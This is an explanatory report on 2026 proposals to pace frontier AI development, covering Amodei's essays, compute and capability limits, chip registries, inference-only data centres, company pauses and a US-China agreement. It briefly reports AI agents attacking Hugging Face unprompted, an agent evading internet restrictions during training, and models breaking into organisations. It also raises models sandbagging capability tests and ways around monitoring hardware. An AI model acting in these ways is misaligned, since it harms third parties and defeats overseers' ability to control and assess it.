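On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and regulatory tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

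Fortune (2026) describes the letter's tools as something to have ready if slowing down ever becomes necessary. The letter doesn't call for an immediate slowdown. The signatories also acknowledged that no company could slow down alone without putting itself at a serious disadvantage, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for slower progress now. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He proposed three steps:

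- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and assess how it trains its models.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of these agreements would need government support for legal reasons.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

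Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for safety research, though he does not want to halt training. He also insists that China must not overtake the democracies in the meantime, and supports controls on chips and chipmaking machines, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November he backed all three export-control bills attached to the defence bill.

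### Rules for training and research

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law. The law would let regulators block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if the risk was unacceptable, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors, and an agency could extend that period. Safety work would be exempt from the wait.

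Amodei prefers limits on capability to caps on training compute. A government would stop companies from training or deploying models above a certain capability unless safety had improved to match, but he doesn't say where the threshold should be.

Compute is easier to measure than capability, but a fixed cap on it weakens quickly. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a company limited to 10²⁷ operations could train a model next year that would need 10²⁸ today. The government would have to cut the cap tenfold every year to hold capability constant. A capability limit avoids this problem, but a company might train its models to do badly on the tests used to enforce it.

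AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is more specific. The group, which writes scenarios of AI development, describes four ways to slow it and calls its proposals tentative.

| Brake | Suggested terms | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their compute to serve outside customers | Leaves no compute for safety research |
| Compute minimums | 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Slows AI most at lower capability levels |
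| Older models only | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk limit | Each company may run a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month | Depends on the assessors' judgement |

The safety minimum relies on publication because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. A company that has to publish its code and results pays the full cost of any new method, while its competitors share the benefit. But the company may keep its best code out of the experiments, which makes them less relevant to its real systems. AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of about 5 per cent and raise it if the arrangement worked.

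Under the full minimums, a company would have 5 per cent of its compute left for improving its models. The group assumes that safety research would add as much progress as another 5 per cent. A company that now uses half its compute to improve its models would therefore have the equivalent of a fifth of that amount. At fivefold annual growth, it would return to its earlier level in about a year. The delay would not recur unless the government kept tightening the minimums.

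Under the nine-month rule, if the best Chinese models match American models from six and a half months earlier, Chinese researchers could use AI assistants about two and a half months ahead of those allowed in American laboratories. This gap matters little while AI assistants add little to research, but it would matter a great deal once they did most of it, which is when the rule is meant to have its largest effect.

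The risk limit reflects how dangerous the group thinks this period could be. As an illustration, the group puts the chance that AI irreversibly takes over at 75 per cent if companies advance at full speed and 40 per cent with the limit in place. Three companies that each ran a 1 per cent monthly risk would together reach a 40 per cent risk in about seventeen months. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

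A good risk assessment would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design, which a compute limit cannot do. But the AI Futures Project warns that companies would press assessors for low estimates, and that a government could use the system to punish a company it disliked. A rule that every company must use 70 per cent of its compute to serve customers is much harder to manipulate.

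### The chip registry

To limit training, a government needs to know where the chips are. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for AI Futures Project, Marsh proposes a registry that lists the location and owner of every AI chip above a certain speed. The United States could use the Defense Production Act to collect records at home. Intelligence agencies could look for foreign data centres, which are large and give off a lot of heat.

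Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement between the United States and China, would extend the registry to both countries. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the group estimates officials could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, partly through Nvidia's and TSMC's sales records.

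The missing 1.5 per cent is still a lot of computing power, about 257,000 of the 17.1 million H100 equivalents in Stanford HAI's world total. Under the assumptions used earlier for the Diffusion Rule, a single cluster of that size could perform 10²⁷ operations in under four months. But it would need about 360 megawatts of power, so it would be hard to hide. Chips scattered across many small sites would be harder to find but much less useful for a large training run.

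A registry by itself has almost no effect on the democracies' share of frontier AI development or on its pace, but it would help officials catch smugglers and enforce limits on training.

### Data centres that can only run models

Companies would resist any limit that forced them to unplug their chips, because they would lose revenue. Marsh therefore wants the government to fund equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. The government would test the equipment on small American data centres and prepare a few thousand installers and auditors. New data centres would have to be ready to be converted quickly.

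Such equipment could use the fact that training changes a model's weights and inference does not. When a data centre loaded a model, a monitor could calculate a short digital fingerprint of the weights and compare it with the fingerprints of approved models. Even a tiny change to the weights would produce a different fingerprint.

Training also needs faster connections between chips than inference does, so a limit on connection speed could restrict training while still allowing inference. Chips that train a model together must repeatedly combine their corrections to its weights. For a model with a trillion 16-bit weights, one full exchange is about 2 terabytes, which takes 40 seconds over a 400-gigabit-per-second link but almost four and a half hours over a one-gigabit link. An answer to a customer is usually a few kilobytes, so the slower link is fast enough. Large models need several chips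 with fast connections even for inference, so the limit would have to apply only to connections between groups of chips.

Neither check is complete. Developers can compress the corrections or exchange them less often. Training also now includes a lot of inference, because models learn from answers that they or other models produce, so a data centre limited to inference could produce training data for use elsewhere. AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on their customers' data. Inspectors could also attach network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, and rerun a sample of requests to check that the approved model gave the answers.

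The group thinks auditors inside the companies would be enough for a domestic rule. An international agreement would need stronger hardware, because a government that wanted to cheat could tamper with the equipment. Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring technology for Plan A to take one to two years to develop.

### What companies have tried

OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 because of security incidents. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company stopped some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

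In September OpenAI announced a broader pause, covering training, testing and most tool use by its most capable models. An agent had evaded internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company set no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in its new safeguards. It has since published test results for a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so it has probably resumed.

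Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks that summer, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

Anthropic's delay in November is closer to deliberate pacing. The company postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and make the model's behaviour safer. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped using each new frontier model to help improve future models until 14 days after its training, except for safety work. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and plans to move or hire more than 100 others.

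These pauses probably slowed the frontier very little. A two-week stop at one company delays that company by two weeks at most, while the others continue. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by the partisan website Freedom Bunker. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

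Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, perhaps because investors expected the delay to be short or the proposed law to bind competitors too.

AI companies have made more progress on admitting outside evaluators than on limiting the pace of development. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that neither company gives them the full access an employee has, partly because each has trade secrets to protect. Evaluators don't slow AI much themselves, but without them each company would have to take its competitors' word that they were obeying a limit.

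### The White House Accord and Congress

In September, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which also favours outside scrutiny over speed limits. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026), none of which limits how fast a company trains its models.

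Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with Democratic support. It would require large developers to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The article's summary of the bill mentions no waiting period or limit on training.

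The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Amodei wants states to remain free to set stricter rules. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and that a combined package could reach a vote in December.

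Some legislators want much stricter limits. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). By early December 2026, companies had adopted a few temporary measures to slow development, but no federal law limited the pace of frontier AI.

### How long a lead lasts

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. But it estimates that if American development stopped, China would take about a year to catch up, because Chinese developers would have no new American models or methods to copy. If the lead is six months, this implies that China would advance at half its present speed without American progress.

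This gives a simple way to calculate how long the coalition could slow down. Let *L* be the lead in months, *c* the fraction of China's progress that depends on copying, and *v* the coalition's speed as a fraction of normal. If both sides normally advance at the same speed, the lead lasts

*L* / ((1 − *c*)(1 − *v*)) months.

If *L* is 6 and *c* is one-half, the coalition could stop for 12 months or advance at half speed for 24. Either choice would delay its progress by 12 months before China caught up. The table shows how other assumptions change the result.

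| Case | Months until the lead is gone: full stop | Half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month lead, half of China's progress copied | 12 | 24 |
| Theft first takes three months off the lead | 6 | 12 |
| China's own research speeds up by a quarter | about 10 | 16 |
| Both the theft and the speed-up | about 5 | 8 |
| Chip controls first add two months to the lead | 16 | 32 |
| None of China's progress depends on copying | 6 | 12 |

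Each extra month of lead allows a full stop to last two months longer, so better security and chip controls matter more to a country that plans to slow down. The theft in the table halves the time available, and a theft that closed the whole gap would leave none.

A cautious government would not use up its whole lead. Its intelligence about Chinese laboratories could be months out of date, and its own companies would need time to restart. If it kept two months in reserve, the full stop in the first case would last eight months instead of twelve.

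Compute minimums would also change how the coalition uses its chips. In the hypothetical world of 120 units, suppose every unit belongs to a frontier developer and half of all compute goes to improving models. The coalition would then use 48 units to improve models and China would use 9. If the minimums cut the coalition's fraction to an effective 10 per cent, it would use 9.6. Its share of the two sides' development compute would fall from 84 to 52 per cent, although it would still own 96 of the 120 units. If chip controls had kept three units from China, the share would be 56 per cent.

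If companies keep buying chips during a year-long pause and their compute grows fivefold, they could begin training runs five times as large when it ends. This would help the coalition regain its lead, but it could also cause the sudden jump in capability that the pause was meant to prevent. AI Futures Project worries about this mainly for international agreements, which could last much longer.

The companies' own limits are short compared with a year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that AI would become extremely dangerous after six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The real delays would be shorter because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

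### Would a brake only help China?

Critics of limiting the pace of AI development argue that China would keep going while the United States slowed down. President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal in those terms, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

AI Futures Project replies that the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. It also points out that American companies cannot yet protect their models from state hackers. If China can steal each new model soon after it is finished, racing ahead gains the United States little, and a slower company has more time to fix its security before it builds something more dangerous.

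These replies are convincing for a temporary slowdown with a known end, but weaker for a long one. After halting development for a year, the coalition would probably have no lead left, and a government that had waited too long would have to race just when AI was most dangerous. AI Futures Project itself thinks that slowing down at home can gain only about a year.

The group is confident that strong limits would be worthwhile around the point when companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to begin sooner. Early limits would give officials practice but could use up months of lead that would be more useful later.

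Other critics distrust whoever would control the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, noting that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, worries about regulators with too much power and rules that only large companies can afford to follow. His concern about the rules has less force against Anthropic's framework. According to The Decoder, it would apply only to developers that train models with at least 10²⁵ operations and also meet a test of size, such as generating over $500 million from AI.

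Limiting only releases would not address the concern about speed. Elon Musk, who supported Amodei's call, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. The companies could then keep using their best models to build better ones, while outsiders would have less warning of new capabilities.

### A verified agreement instead of a lead

Marsh doubts that a race is a good way to buy time. He considers a plan in which the US government builds a lead of at least a year, then uses that time for safety research done largely by AI systems. The government would cooperate with willing developers and sabotage the others, including those in China. The present lead is four to eight months, so the government would first have to speed up or hold China back further.

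China might respond to such a plan by escalating, and it is unclear how the race would end. Marsh thinks an agreement between the United States and China would carry at most half this plan's risk of AI or a small group of people taking over.

A stronger American position could help or hinder that agreement. The prospect of losing might persuade a reluctant China to negotiate, but if the two sides were already close to a deal, a larger lead could convince Washington that it didn't need one. Export controls also encourage smuggling, which makes a registry less complete, and Chinese production of chips, which American sales records would not show. Marsh is more hopeful about combining strict controls on chipmaking machines with sales of chips whose location can be verified.

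*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the compute used for training and ban certain research. Members would track chips and check how others used them. Inspectors would have to confirm that known data centres followed the rules and that nobody was hiding a large one. If they succeeded, each government could slow down without losing its position to the other, and the agreement could last for years instead of months.

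Such a deal would slow AI much more than domestic limits would, but it would not raise the coalition's share. China would keep its chips, and might gain access to more, while accepting the same limits as the United States. The coalition could keep its present advantage in compute but could not use it to move further ahead.

The United States and China have taken only small steps toward cooperation on AI so far. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance. That reaction is unsurprising, since the plan pairs cooperation on safety with tighter export controls.

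Marsh suggests starting with an agreement to share information about AI progress and inspect each other's large data centres, without limiting either side. The agreement would test whether verification works before anyone had to rely on it. He also argues for starting soon, because each year there are more chips to find and China has more factories of its own.
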